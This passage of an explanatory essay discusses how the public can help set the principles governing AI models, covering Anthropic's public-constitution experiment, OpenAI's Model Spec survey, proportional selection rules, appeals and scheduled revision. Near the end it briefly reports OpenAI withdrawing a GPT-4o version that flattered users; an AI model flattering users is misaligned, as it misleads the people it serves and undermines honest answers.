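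This score can rank a statement above one that more people approve of. Suppose 95% of a group of 60 people and 40% of a group of 40 approve of one statement, and 70% of each group approve of another. The first has more support overall, 73% compared with 70%, but its product is lower, 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 compared with 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Like the Nash product, this score protects a group from losing out completely. But it also leaves out statements that divide people, so the final document may not cover the questions on which they most need a fair rule. The researchers also removed some statements, merged similar ones and rewrote them in a form suitable for training.

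The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on principles written by Anthropic. The two sets overlapped by about half, and the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The models performed similarly in language and maths, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. This suggests that public input doesn't have to make a model less capable, but comparing two models can't show that public principles generally reduce bias. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this research to the list it used for its Claude 3 models, but the company chose which of the public's ideas to adopt.

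Bachmann and colleagues object that the process offers no formal guarantees. They propose choosing principles the way a committee is elected, since voting theorists have developed rules for electing committees that represent groups proportionately. If a document has room for ten principles and 40% of participants agree on a separate set of priorities, such a rule could reserve about four places for them. This would give minorities more influence, but the principles might then contradict each other, and someone would have to decide which takes precedence.

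OpenAI's survey had a narrower purpose, which was to find where people's rankings of sample answers differed from what its Model Spec implied. The company turned these differences into proposed changes and adopted some of them. The survey found broad agreement with the existing document, but participants had no power to require a change. *CoVal*, the 2026 dataset about what people want from answers, contains more of participants' reasoning because they were asked for explicit criteria. Since the dataset is public, outsiders can try other ways of combining the ratings, but OpenAI still decides what to do with the results.

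These projects show that ordinary people can contribute usable principles and priorities, but none shows that a large public can govern a commercial AI system. Participants had less control over systems that served more people. That may be partly because companies don't want to give up control, but it is also harder to share control among millions of users than among the people connected to one charity.

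### Publishing, contesting and revising the rule

A developer can do a lot to make its process more legitimate without waiting for an ideal assembly. It should start by publishing its rule before collecting people's preferences, including whose preferences count, how much weight they have and which answers are excluded. An example from medicine suggests why such criteria should be open to inspection. Das recalls a committee in 1960s Seattle that had real power to choose which patients would get dialysis, but relied heavily on its members' ideas of social worth, which unfairly favoured people of higher economic status.

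Publishing how far the weights could change without changing the result also helps people see when an argument about weights would affect what the assistant does. In the basic income example, C would still have the highest total if each of the 40 counted three times as much as each of the 60. If C were not an option, doubling the weight of the 40 would be enough to change the best answer from A to B.

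The developer should record dissent along with the reasons for it. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a ranking shows what people prefer but not why. One group may value free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants to limit harmful speech to protect dignity. If the developer records only their rankings, the disagreement looks like a difference in taste, and nobody can tell which arguments or evidence might resolve it. A written constitution keeps more of the meaning than a ranking does, but Edelman and colleagues warn that vague text can fail in new situations. For instance, an AI moderator might ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. Worked examples and a record of disputed cases would make such failures easier to find.

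People then need to be able to appeal to a panel that is independent of the staff who made the decision. The panel should be able to hear complaints that the developer misapplied the rule or that the rule itself is wrong. If the 40 appeal against the removal of answer B, the panel might find that only one paragraph is misleading. The developer could then correct that paragraph and put B back in the draw. If the panel upholds the removal, it should explain why, so that the 40 can bring new evidence later.

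Finally, the developer should set a date for revising the rule. Preferences change, and Gabriel's worry about moral error applies to the developer's experts as much as to the public. Bachmann and colleagues suggest looking at decisions over time to find groups that a system keeps disregarding. In their example, a student-advice chatbot keeps leaving out a university that offers suitable courses. One omission might be reasonable, but a long series of them would be a reason to change the rule.

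The date should be fixed in advance, because a developer who can repeat a consultation at will can keep going until it likes the result. A random sample of 50 people has about a 6% chance of reversing a 60–40 majority. The chance that at least one of ten separate samples does so is

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46, or 46%.

The process needs an exception for emergencies. OpenAI was right to withdraw the version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days instead of waiting for a consultation. A reasonable rule would let staff make urgent changes that expire unless an independent body later approves them.

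A token process can include all of these steps on paper. Warning signs include a developer asking for opinions after it has made the decision, asking only about minor details, or rejecting proposals without giving reasons. High satisfaction among participants is weak evidence of real influence, because the students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment felt better for speaking even when the goal was already fixed. The share of proposals adopted can also mislead, since a developer that adopts 80% of the public's proposals may have planned those changes anyway.

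A better test is to have the company state, before the consultation, what it plans to do and which results would change its plan. Outsiders can then compare the plan with the final objective. A match doesn't prove that the consultation was token, since the public may have liked the plan. But if the company can't name any result that would change its plan, participants have good reason to think their answers didn't matter.
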